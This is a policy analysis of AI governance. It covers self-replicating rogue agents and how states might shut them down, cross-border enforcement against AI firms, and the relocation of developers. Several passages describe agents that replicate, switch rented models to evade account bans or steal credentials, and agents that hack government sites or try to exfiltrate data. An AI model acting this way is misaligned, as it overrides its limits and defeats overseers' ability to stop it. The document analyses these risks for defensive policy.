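Whether an agent could support itself depends partly on its bills. Air and colleagues put the price of renting a chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour. At the higher price, each copy would cost

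$2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $17,500 a year.

At $48 a day each, a thousand copies would need more than $17 million a year. A competent fraudster can earn $48 a day, but it is less clear that a model can if it fails two times in three against servers with no defences. It would also compete with human criminals, who can use the same or better models, and with honest businesses that use AI legally.

Earning money also exposes an agent to detection. It needs accounts, customers and a way to receive payments, and any bank or cloud provider involved may ask who it is. Fraud also produces victims who complain. The agent could steal computing power instead of renting it, but the owners of the machines might notice.

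An agent that spreads quickly is easier to detect. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes this as a trade-off that favours defenders, since it is conspicuous when files of several gigabytes arrive on a television box. Such files stand out much less in a data centre, where large transfers and busy chips are normal. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, while Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy. An agent could therefore make many copies before a typical company noticed the first, if it could find enough machines.

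A large, self-supporting population of agents looks unlikely with the open-weight models Palisade tested, though a small one that survives on neglected machines seems more plausible. METR's argument gets stronger as models improve, because a better model earns more money and makes fewer noticeable mistakes.

### Agents that leave the weights behind

An agent can also move without taking a model along. Its instructions, memory and notes are ordinary files, often small, and it can pay a provider by the token to use a model. If those files total one megabyte, they are about a millionth the size of the weights of Mistral Large 4.

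*personality self replicators*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argues that this kind of replication has received too little attention. Copying weights is hard for current models because the files are large and some developers have begun to guard against it. Neither obstacle applies to an agent built with software such as OpenClaw, which people run on their own computers. The post says that Moltbunker, a project that claimed to let agents copy themselves to machines outside any person's direct control, was probably a cryptocurrency scam, but that a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year.

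A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post adds that such an agent could switch models almost as easily as it changes its instructions. It probably couldn't retrain its model, because it would use the best models, which it can only rent.

Suppose an agent keeps its files on a server in Brazil and rents a model from an American company. If the company detects misuse and closes the account, the agent loses access to the model but keeps its files. It can then continue by opening an account with a provider in Singapore, perhaps with a different model and slightly different abilities. According to TechRadar, Anthropic considered a scenario in which such an agent steals people's login details for commercial AI services, so that somebody else pays.

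Guarding weights does not stop this, since no weights move. Limits on large chip rentals do not stop it either, because a single agent uses only a small share of a provider's capacity. Providers have more power over such an agent than over one that carries its weights, because they can close its account. But if only American providers check their customers and share warnings, the agent can move to a provider elsewhere that hosts an open-weight model, which strengthens the case for a common standard of customer checks.

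A determined agent could still switch to a small model on a machine it had taken over. It would be less capable with that model, which would help defenders somewhat.

### Switching off every copy

Palisade's experiment left working copies in four countries. In a real incident, American police could have seized the American server, but that wouldn't have affected the other three. To stop those, Canadian, Finnish and Indian authorities would have had to act too, along with the authorities of any other country the copies had reached by then.

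Any one of those states can prevent a complete shutdown by doing nothing. It may lack the staff or legal power to act, disbelieve the warning, or suspect that the country asking for help wants access to its networks for other reasons.

Partial success is worth less than it seems, because the remaining copies keep multiplying. Suppose the number of copies doubles every three days and a tenth of them are in countries that don't respond. If every other country deletes all its copies on the same day, the population returns to its old size after 3.3 doublings, or

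3.3 × 3 days ≈ 10 days,

as long as there are still vulnerable machines to infect. Countries that have cleaned up therefore have to fix the flaws as well, or the copies will come back across the border.

RAND has examined what a government might do if ordinary measures failed. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer considered three responses on a worldwide scale:

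- **Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion high above the Earth can damage electronics and power grids across a wide area. Covering the world's data centres would take many explosions, and hardened equipment might survive them. They would also cut power to hospitals and water systems, and another nuclear state could mistake them for an attack.
- **Shutting down the internet.** Nobody has a switch for the whole network, because thousands of organisations run its parts independently and traffic finds its way round gaps. A shutdown would need their cooperation, and it would also cut off the people coordinating the response. Copies on machines that were already running would keep running.
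- **Specialised AI.** One program might hunt down rogue copies and delete them, while another might multiply and use up the computing power that they need. Either would have to enter computers in many countries, and its makers could lose control of it too.

Vermeer found none of these dependable, and the first two could easily do more harm than the agent they were meant to stop. The third would do the least damage but take the most preparation, since someone would have to build and test the program beforehand and other countries would have to agree to let it in. The study is most useful as an argument for acting early, while there are few enough copies to remove them one machine at a time.

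Even then, governments would have to agree about what had happened. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, people playing senior American officials responded to a cyberattack by rogue AI, and their international response depended on whom they held responsible. A government would naturally threaten or retaliate against a rival state that was behind an attack. But if nobody controls the agents, that rival may be hosting some of the copies, and its help is essential. Retaliating by mistake would lose that help.

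A week passed before OpenAI identified its own agents, which suggests how long such confusion could last. If the agents had been running on captured machines in several countries, investigators would have had to gather evidence from governments that might suspect each other. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September could help if each side believed the other's account. A treaty-based off-switch would do more, but it would work only on chips that responded to it.

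For household devices, older methods may work better. In 2016, a network of hijacked cameras and routers called Mirai disrupted much of the American internet. During the attacks, internet providers warned infected customers and limited them to a short list of safe websites. Anthropic suggests doing this again. It also points to Britain, which bans internet-connected devices with easily guessable default passwords. Such a rule protects a country wherever an infection starts, and the government can enforce it against shops and importers at home. It doesn't cover devices people already own, or those in countries without a similar rule.

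### The number that matters

The dispute over self-spreading models could be settled with a measurement borrowed from the study of epidemics: how many working copies each copy makes before someone removes it. Call this number R. Roughly,

R = attempts per day × chance of success × days before removal.

If a copy attacks one machine a day, succeeds 5% of the time and survives for ten days, it makes an average of 0.5 new copies (R = 0.5), and the population dies out. If it succeeds 20% of the time, R is 2 and each generation is twice as large as the last. Sceptics and alarmed researchers are in effect arguing about whether R is above or below 1, and they can't yet tell from the experiments done so far.

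A better experiment would use a large, isolated network with the same mix of ordinary machines as the real internet, most of them patched. The agent would have to copy its own weights, find its own targets and pay for any rented servers with test money it had earned. A team of defenders with the tools and staffing of a typical company would try to remove it. The test would have to run for weeks, because Palisade's lasted less than three hours, which is too short to show whether an agent could survive. Researchers would repeat the test with each new generation of open-weight models.

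A separate test is needed to measure how inclined models are to copy themselves. Researchers would give agents long, ordinary jobs on the same network, where they could copy themselves but had no instruction to do so and no hint of a shutdown. Even a low rate of copying would matter for a model that runs millions of jobs a day.

Governments could also test how quickly they can remove a model that has spread. Four of them could each host a few harmless copies on machines whose locations the others didn't know, then time how long it took to find and delete the last one. If that took ten days, copies doubling every three days would have multiplied tenfold by then.

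## Can a state enforce its rules on a model or developer abroad

That exercise would need four governments that wanted to help each other. More often, a state acts alone against a foreign company or a model file that anyone can download. Several such attempts have gone far enough to show which orders foreign companies obey.

A state can enforce its rules most easily on companies at home. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of the June 2026 order because its staff, servers and bank accounts were all within reach of the government that issued it. A government rarely has the same reach over a company abroad.

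### Clearview AI and the uncollected fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photographs of faces from the web and sells police forces a tool for searching them. It has no office in the European Union. Between 2022 and 2024 the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France fined it €20 million each, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had ignored its order. The total is

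20 + 20 + 20 + 5.2 + 30.5 = €95.7 million.

Clearview appears to have paid none of it, and its database is still used in America. American courts have traditionally refused to collect other governments' fines. They enforce ordinary foreign damages awards more readily, so a private claimant may have a better chance of collecting than a regulator. The Dutch authority has considered holding Clearview's directors personally liable, which could affect those who want to travel to Europe.

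Britain took more than three years to establish whether its law applied to Clearview. Its regulator fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 on the ground that the company served only foreign police and security agencies, and a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025.

*From Transfers to Takedowns*, the Cross-Border Data Forum's summary of an article by the legal scholar Theodore Christakis, presents Clearview as the prime example of a gap in enforcement against companies that have no base in the EU and refuse to cooperate. DeepSeek has no base there either, but it has cooperated with some authorities and not with others.

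### DeepSeek's app

DeepSeek launched its app worldwide on 15 January 2025. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, asked what the company did with Italians' personal data. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, the company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed the app from the Italian stores, and that EU data protection law did not apply to it.

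The authority disagreed because people in Italy were using the service. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing their data immediately. By then the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but existing users could still log in through the website.

The order seems to have changed little. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months later, officials at a different Italian regulator, the competition and consumer authority, typed a greeting into DeepSeek's web chat and received a reply. They recorded the exchange in AGCM (2025), a decision on a separate complaint about whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false.

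This second authority obtained much more from DeepSeek. The company said it had no premises outside China, yet it asked to see the case file, attended a hearing in September 2025 and offered commitments to place a permanent warning in Italian under the chat window, translate its terms of use and work on reducing false answers. The authority noted that this would be the first version of the site adapted to a single country. It accepted the commitments in December, and the warnings were in place by April 2026, according to AGCM (2026).

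One Italian authority had ordered DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data, while the consumer authority was improving the service for them. The communications regulator argued that the complaint belonged to it because DeepSeek worked like a search engine. The consumer authority disagreed, partly because a search engine responds to "How are you?" with links to a song by Dalida instead of a reply.

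DeepSeek admitted that it had overlooked some of South Korea's data protection rules, and new downloads of the app stopped there in mid-February 2025. The service became available again at the end of April, according to Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026), which reproduces a Reuters summary. The suspension gave the company a reason to negotiate because it wanted to return.

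Germany had less success. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) objected that DeepSeek was sending users' conversations, files and locations to China, where Europeans have no enforceable rights over them. In May 2025 she asked the company to stop the transfers, make them lawful or withdraw the app from German stores, and it did none of these. The Edge Singapore (2025) reports that she decided against a fine because she could not have enforced it in China.

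Instead, on 27 June, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Both companies have European subsidiaries and a great deal to lose, but they refused to act on the report, according to her office's annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2025* of the Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit. At the end of the year she was preparing a complaint against the refusals, and a dispute procedure was a possible next step.

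Christakis thinks she chose the wrong legal tool. Her notice only informed the stores of an allegation, while another article of the same act provides for binding orders that the recipient can appeal. He also doubts her allegation of an unlawful data "transfer", because EU guidelines do not use that term for a foreign company collecting data directly from users. Apple and Google therefore had legal reasons to refuse, and the episode doesn't show that app stores would defy a binding order with a stronger legal basis.

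DeepSeek probably responded differently because the two authorities wanted different things. Adding a warning in Italian takes almost no work, whereas the Berlin authority in effect asked a company that keeps its data in China to build a separate service for Germany. DeepSeek also offered its chat for free and told the Italian authority that it did no advertising in Italy, so it had little revenue to protect.

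### DeepSeek's weights

None of these measures affected R1's weights, which DeepSeek had published in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share them. The weights stayed on Hugging Face throughout, so an Italian company could download the model on the day of the order and run it in Milan.

This is hardly a failure for a data protection authority, because a copy in Milan need not send conversations to China, which was the main objection to the app. But if the authority had objected to what the model could do, such as help someone write malware, removing the app would have been nearly useless, because the people the authority most wanted to stop would have used the weights instead.

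A model's weights can themselves raise a data protection problem, because they can absorb personal information from the training text. The annual report of Berlin's data protection commissioner warns that it may then be impossible to erase a person's details without deleting the whole model or retraining it. Once a developer has published the model, this applies to every copy. The commissioner concludes that people must be able to object before training, which implies that an order afterwards would come too late.

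### Is a trained model an illegal import?

A state could avoid pursuing foreign developers if its law treated a model's weights as contraband. Anyone who imported them or kept them on a server in the country might then be liable, as a dealer in pirated films would be. Two copyright judgments from November 2025 point in different directions.

Getty Images, an American picture agency, sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, for training on its photographs. During the trial in the English High Court, Getty dropped the claim about training because it had no evidence that any training had happened in Britain, but it kept a claim about importation. English law forbids a business to import an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have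 been an infringement.

The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed with Getty on the first part. She held that an article need not be a physical thing, so a downloaded file can count as one. She saw no reason to exclude electronic copies, even though Parliament had written the rule with objects such as books and records in mind.

She then decided that the weights were not a copy. Training on Getty's pictures had changed them, but the finished model did not store the pictures and never had. Getty argued that this shouldn't matter, because making the model in Britain would have involved unlawful copying. The judge answered that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy, as a memory chip does while it holds a pirated game.

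Getty won a narrow point on trade marks because some early versions of the model produced images with Getty's watermark. It lost on the main question, so Stable Diffusion remained lawful to import under this part of copyright law. The judge later gave Getty permission to take that question to the Court of Appeal.

A week after the English ruling, a Munich court decided a case that GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had brought against OpenAI. GEMA showed that ChatGPT would reproduce much of the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple requests. OpenAI said that its models stored no specific texts, only what they had learned from the training data as a whole, and that users were responsible for what they asked for.

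The court found that the lyrics were in the model. The texts it produced were too long and too close to the originals for coincidence, so the training must have fixed them in the weights. Copyright covers copies in any form, including those that people need a machine to perceive, so it made no difference that the words were spread over many numbers and nobody could read them directly. A German exception allows copying to analyse large amounts of text, but the court held that it does not cover keeping whole works in the finished model. It also held OpenAI, rather than the user, responsible for the answers. OpenAI said it disagreed with the judgment, which was open to appeal.

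The two rulings conflict less than they seem. The London court worked on the basis that the model stored no pictures, while in the Munich case the model reproduced the songs. A model may contain copies of a few works that appeared often in its training data and none of the millions that appeared once. If so, a court has to consider each work separately, and the claimant has to get the model to reproduce it.

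OpenAI can add a filter that stops ChatGPT from printing lyrics, but the developer of an open-weight model can't add one to copies that other people hold. If the Munich court's reasoning is upheld, each copy that had memorised a song might infringe copyright on every German server that stored it. Songwriters could then demand that hosts and download sites delete the file, without involving a regulator or finding the developer, though they would still have to find the copies. Because these claims would rest on copyright, a state worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons would need a separate law making it illegal to possess certain weights.

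### An agent reaches in from abroad

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and opened files that were not public. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the government said the agent had seen no personal information.

The weights stayed with OpenAI, so the problem of copies didn't arise. What Australia lacked was knowledge. OpenAI told the government on 10 September,

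12 + 31 + 31 + 10 = 84 days

after the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it two weeks later, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend".

That statement may also be a defence. Australia claims authority over computer crimes whose results occur on its territory. But its basic offence of unauthorised access requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and an AI agent is not a person. Prosecutors would have to show that the company, or someone who worked for it, had that intent and knowledge.

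A parliamentary hearing followed in October. Australian parliamentary committees can generally summon people and documents in the country. If someone refuses, the house concerned can punish them for contempt, with up to six months in prison for an individual or a fine of up to A$25,000 for a company. OpenAI announced a Sydney office in 2025, which gives a committee someone in the country to summon. But a committee has no practical way to compel an engineer in San Francisco or seize records there. It also can't order the company to change a model, pay compensation or report the next incident sooner, which would require legislation or an agreement with the company.

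Canada was in an even weaker position because it had no confirmed culprit to question. Transluce, an American research organisation, found that agents had made crude attempts to hack the national archives' website on 28 May and 9 June. It told the government on 28 September, four months after the first attempt. The attempts resembled activity Transluce had seen from OpenAI's agents, but Transluce couldn't attribute them with confidence. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and was in touch with Canadian officials. The government found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems.

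For both governments, punishing a foreign company would have been easier than discovering a reason to punish it. For hosted agents, requiring companies to report intrusions promptly as a condition of selling in the country might achieve more than larger fines.

### Keeping a foreign model off the state's own computers

A state has the firmest control over its own offices, where it can restrict a model without the developer's cooperation. Australia, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Taiwan restricted government use of DeepSeek in 2025, according to Newsmax.

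The widest of these orders came from the US Department of Homeland Security, which told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order is dated 24 July 2026, and the department made it public on 19 October. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the secretary's letter to 26 June. Military and intelligence systems have separate orders, which Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes as narrower. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

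The order also applies to contractors with the relevant clause in their contracts. They must make reasonable inquiries about whether they or their subcontractors used DeepSeek in the work, and report anything they find within three business days, as the law firm Wiley explains in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Agencies had 60 days from the date of the order to ask for an exception, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). That period, counted from 24 July, ended on 22 September, four weeks before contractors could read the order.

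The order is less clear about weights that an agency downloads and runs itself. Most of the dangers the department lists come from DeepSeek's own service, which stores data in China and collects personal details when people open accounts. A copy on an American server does neither. But the department also warns that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, and that risk applies to any copy. The order also covers everything DeepSeek supplies, which surely includes its weights. The safer reading is therefore that agencies have to delete downloaded copies.

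The order is harder to apply to derived models. It also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) takes to include tools built on DeepSeek's models. But DeepSeek has also trained several smaller models from Meta and Alibaba on R1's answers and released the resulting models. If an American company trained its own model this way, the product would contain none of DeepSeek's weights, and a contractor could disagree in good faith with the government about whether to report it.

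A test in October suggested that running a model on one's own machines may not keep data from going abroad. Cohere, a Canadian developer, was evaluating Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, then listed what was on the machine and tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. The upload failed because the test environment had no outside connection.

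Cohere says it can't tell whether this was deliberate. The model may have learned the behaviour during training, if its developer's test machines routinely used such an address, or someone may have built in a way for it to contact its developer. Researchers who looked at the evidence thought the training explanation more likely. Some critics suspected that Cohere's method had steered the model, though Cohere says the original attempt happened without any steering. Cohere published its raw records so that others could try to reproduce the behaviour. Alibaba had not commented when the report appeared. Cohere also sells models to governments and stands to gain if they come to distrust free Chinese models.

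The behaviour was rare, at fewer than one call in 100,000. But a large department might make a million calls a day, and at the top of that range it would see

1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10 attempts a day.

A firewall that blocks unapproved outgoing connections would stop all ten. The department can enforce that rule on its own network without knowing Alibaba's intentions. The American order names only DeepSeek, so it doesn't cover this model. Cohere has asked governments to clarify whether such restrictions apply to models running on their own computers.

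### Four months of European powers

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. No fine or request to withdraw a model appears to have been made public since then, so the Commission's actions add little to this record yet.

This is weak evidence about whether the powers work. The Italian consumer authority took more than eight months from opening its case to accepting a warning label, even though the company cooperated. The Commission's first formal steps will probably be to demand documents or access to a model, and large American developers with European customers have good reason to comply. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights and sells little in Europe would be a much better test.

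### Where pressure still works

States have tried to apply pressure at several points, and the publication of weights affects them differently.

| Point of pressure | What has happened | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's assets | Clearview AI has apparently left nearly €96 million in European fines unpaid | A fine may affect the next release but recalls nothing |
| App stores | DeepSeek withdrew its own app in Italy; Apple and Google refused Berlin's request | Fails, since nobody needs the app |
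| Model repositories | A developer's own deletion led others to post a mirror | Mostly fails, though it puts off casual users |
| Hosts | US civilian agencies must clear DeepSeek from their own systems | Works inside the country, one operator at a time |
| Users | Several governments have bound their officials, and the US its contractors | Works on people who obey |

The evidence on repositories comes from a company. In August 2024 the American firm Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, but other users posted a mirror of the same weights there and people went on downloading them. A state could go further than Runway by ordering Hugging Face to remove the mirrors too, at least for visitors from its own territory, but it would have to keep looking for new copies under new names.

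A state can still enforce its rules on hosts and users within its borders, wherever the weights came from. But the authority has to know which company is running the model, and a model that somebody has renamed and trained further may be hard to recognise. A ban on using the model will also do little to stop criminals, who are already breaking more serious laws.

Once a model is published, a state can no longer affect everyone with one order and has to deal with operators separately. That may be enough when the aim is to protect government data or stop honest companies from selling a dangerous service, but it won't work when a single remaining copy can do serious harm.

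### Cases worth watching

The appeals in London and Munich could change enforcement the most. If higher courts agree that weights can contain copies of works, private claimants will have a reason to search for infringing models and pursue hosts and repositories at their own expense. Otherwise, only new legislation will make a file of weights unlawful in itself.

A binding order to Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek's app would show whether Berlin's attempt failed because it was not binding or because app stores will resist any such demand. The Commission could learn more by acting against a developer that has published a model with systemic risk and has no European assets. Such a developer might appoint a representative in the hope of selling in Europe one day, or it might leave the fine unpaid, as Clearview did.

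Nobody seems to have measured the effect of a state ordering a repository to withhold a model. A researcher could count downloads in that country, along with mirrors elsewhere, for three months before and after the order. If total use fell by half, such orders would be worth including in policy even though some people would still get the model.

The American order will soon produce its own figures. Contractors must search their systems and report what they find, so the government could publish how many reports it received and how many concerned downloaded weights rather than DeepSeek's service. Inspectors could then check a sample of contractors that had reported nothing, which would show how often companies with strong reasons to comply fail to notice which model they are running.

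## Do strict rules make developers leave

Because a state has most power over companies at home, a developer that dislikes the rules can threaten to move. If it goes, the state loses jobs and taxes as well as its hold over the next model. But "leaving" can mean any of four things:

- The company moves its headquarters and senior staff.
- The company stays, but trains or hosts its models in another country.
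- The company keeps a product out of the strict market and changes nothing else.
- The company threatens to do one of these while lobbying against the rule.

Late releases, threats to leave and actual departures each need their own evidence. An app that reaches Germany six months late doesn't show that any engineer would leave Germany. Neither does a threat to leave, because a company can make one with almost no effort or risk.

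### When moving pays

In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game with three moves. First, a government makes a rule for its own territory. Companies then comply, withdraw from the market or evade the rule. Evading it means moving an activity to a more lenient country while still hoping to sell in the strict one. Finally, the government tolerates the evasion or extends its rule to conduct abroad.

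Evasion is easier for digital services than for cars, which customs officers can stop at a port. Even so, the article observes in general terms, without counting cases, that evasion is "relatively rare", partly because companies expect the government to make that last move.

An example shows why the last move matters. Suppose a developer based in country A earns €250 million a year in profit from customers there. A new safety law would cost it €40 million a year. Moving to country B, which has no such law, would cost €300 million once, or €60 million a year over five years. B might also offer a tax break worth €30 million a year. The table gives the yearly cost of each response in millions of euros.

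| Response | Law binds developers based in A | Law binds anyone who sells in A |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and comply | 40 | 40 |
| Move to B, keep selling in A | 60 | 100 |
| The same, with B's tax break | 30 | 70 |
| Stay in A, stop selling there | 290 | 250 |

If the law binds only developers based in A, the company leaves once B offers the tax break. If the law binds everyone who sells in A, as the EU's AI Act does, moving only adds to the company's costs. In a small market, though, a company that earned just €10 million a year would stop selling rather than pay €40 million to comply. A small country that regulates sellers therefore risks losing products more than developers.

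B's tax break may be a sound investment. If the developer brings B €50 million a year in wages and other taxes, B gains €20 million after the tax break, and the developer is €10 million better off than if it had stayed in A. A bears the loss, along with any harm the law would have prevented. Lancieri and colleagues treat this sharing of gains as a form of regulatory capture, in which companies in effect pay a state to stay lenient. They cite Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation and then had more reason to please them. Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched its incentives.

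The example leaves out time, which may be a frontier developer's largest loss from moving. A move that interrupted research for six months would use up most of the developer's lead over published models.

### Four ways the rules could settle

Lancieri and colleagues expect competition between governments to end in one of four arrangements. Which one emerges depends on how much governments disagree and how much companies save by selling the same product everywhere.

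| Arrangement | When it arises | Example from the article |
|---|---|---|
| Many local regimes | Rules differ, but adapting the product is cheap | Consumer protection |
| Harmonisation | Differences are costly, and governments are willing to narrow them | Competition law |
| One regime imposed by a large market | Companies adopt its strict rule everywhere, and other governments don't object | USB-C ports on iPhones |
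| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Rules on online content |

For AI, they predict fragmentation with occasional cooperation among friendly countries, because governments increasingly treat the technology as a matter of national security. They doubt that the EU will manage to export its rules through the Brussels effect.

If they are right, a developer cannot escape every strict regime with a single move. But it can choose whose investors, chips and customers it wants access to, and that choice seems to explain the best-known relocation of an AI company so far.

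### Manus goes to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent that does tasks such as booking travel or sorting job applications. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing in 2022 and builds on other companies' models instead of training large ones itself. After Manus launched in March 2025, the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round. The US Treasury was soon reviewing whether the investment fell under new rules on American money going into Chinese AI, according to Malay Mail (2025).

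By the middle of that year, the founders had replaced the Beijing structure with a Cayman Islands holding company and an operating company in Singapore. UTS (2026), an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, says they transferred 40 core engineers and laid off the rest of the 120 employees.

Sources give different reasons for Manus's move to Singapore. Internet Governance Project's *Identity engineering* (2026) emphasises American investment rules and the company's wish to use American models such as Claude. *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) suggests that a Singaporean company could also have bought advanced Nvidia chips more easily, though Manus denied that chips were the reason. KrASIA's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?* cites reports that the company mainly wanted to reduce its exposure to tightening regulation in China.

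Only KrASIA's version sounds like a case of a developer fleeing strict rules at home, but "tightening regulation" covers far more than safety. The American restrictions depended on the company's links to China and would have applied no matter how safe the product was.

In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion and that the start-up would close its operations in China. On 27 April 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. By then Manus's staff had joined Meta's AI team and its investors had received their money.

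The commission gave no public explanation. Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer who advises on such deals, infers in *The Meta-Manus deal* that the regulators based their decision on the Chinese origins of the technology, data and engineers rather than on the Singapore address. His inference fits the outcome but is unconfirmed.

China also had practical ways to apply pressure. It had reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country, and Tencent, one of the shareholders that had sold to Meta, is Chinese. Singapore, where Manus had moved, did not fight for the company. A headline for earlier coverage, linked in Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026), reports that Singapore said in July that nobody had broken local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns.

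The separation took about four months. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that Meta had put up a data barrier between the two companies and that Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy their company back. Tencent and other earlier shareholders eventually bought it back for $2 billion, according to market sources who spoke to Caixin.

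Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September with its founders in charge. In October it raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* adds that the company is still based in Singapore but is hiring teams to build products for the "domestic market", presumably China.

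The relocation succeeded in that the headquarters stayed in Singapore, but China kept enough power over the founders and shareholders to reverse a sale between an American buyer and a Singaporean company. Gordon notes that two other companies with Chinese roots had already gained less from Singapore than they hoped. TikTok's headquarters there did not protect it from an American ban, and the fashion retailer Shein never got its New York listing. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, warns that "neutrality is not insulation" for the city-state.

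Gordon cites a Bloomberg report that Beijing was considering making Chinese AI companies seek approval before taking American investment, which would stop some of them before they could leave. Gordon expects some founders to set up abroad from the start. Relocation statistics would miss these founders because their companies would never have moved.

### Training in a more lenient country

Moving a training run is much easier than moving a company, because the developer can rent a data centre abroad and leave its staff where they are. The Chinese engineers who took hard drives to Malaysia did this because they were short of chips, not to escape a safety law.

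Copyright gives developers the clearest incentive to move work abroad. Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where courts ruled the copying fair use. Europeans could search the scanned books, and Google avoided liability under EU copyright law because the scanning had taken place elsewhere. Lancieri and colleagues think AI developers have a similar reason to train outside the EU while the reach of European copyright law remains unsettled. Stability AI benefited in court because Getty lacked evidence that any training had happened in Britain, but this doesn't prove that the company chose where to train for legal reasons.

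Safety duties give less reason to move. The AI Act counts the operations used to train a model wherever they took place, so a developer that sells in France gains nothing by training in Texas. Electricity may matter more than either. When Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that developers "may be forced to relocate overseas", it was warning about a lack of power for data centres, not about safety rules.

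### Products that arrive late

Companies do withhold products, and they say so publicly. Lancieri and colleagues report that Apple and Meta kept their latest AI models out of Europe. Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Google and Meta have gone further over other kinds of regulation, pulling services out of Russia, China, Spain, Australia and Canada rather than comply with local requirements.

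The two European cases are mainly about competition and training data rather than AI safety. Apple objected to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes large platforms open up to rivals. It delayed its Apple Intelligence features on European iPhones until the spring of 2025, about five months after the American launch. Meta was at odds with European regulators over its use of people's posts for training. It published the weights of its Llama 3.2 vision models under a licence that granted no rights to individuals and companies based in the EU.

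Withholding a product hurts customers in the strict market and any local business that would have built on it. It doesn't strengthen a lenient country's laboratories or let the developer escape regulation. A regulator may reasonably accept a five-month wait for a writing assistant in return for rules it thinks worthwhile, and other countries may discover the product's faults in the meantime. The delay does more harm if the product is a tool for finding flaws in hospital software.

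Outsiders also can't easily check why a product is late. A company may need time for translation or have too few servers, but blaming the regulator gives it an excuse and helps its lobbying.

### Threats, and the race with China

In May 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. Within days its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had no plans to leave. The EU adopted the Act the following year, and OpenAI stayed.

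By 2025 the industry was warning less that developers would leave than that the United States would lose to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes leading developers' March submissions on the White House's AI plan. OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state laws could impose "burdensome compliance requirements" that weakened American competitiveness and security. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

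This argument applies even if no developer moves. If American companies have to satisfy dozens of different state laws while their Chinese rivals don't, the rivals could pull ahead, and the most advanced work would then happen in China under Chinese rules. A state legislature would have made its citizens no safer, because they would face the same capabilities from a developer it couldn't regulate.

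Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained by skipping safeguards will last, that safeguards noticeably slow development, and that the safety a country gains by being first outweighs the danger from the missing safeguards. Abiri challenges the first assumption by citing a public ranking in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

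China's 2023 measures on generative AI require developers to file details of their algorithms with the authorities, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". Chinese companies closed most of the gap with their American rivals while these binding rules were in force, which weakens the argument that American developers can't compete under rules because China has none.

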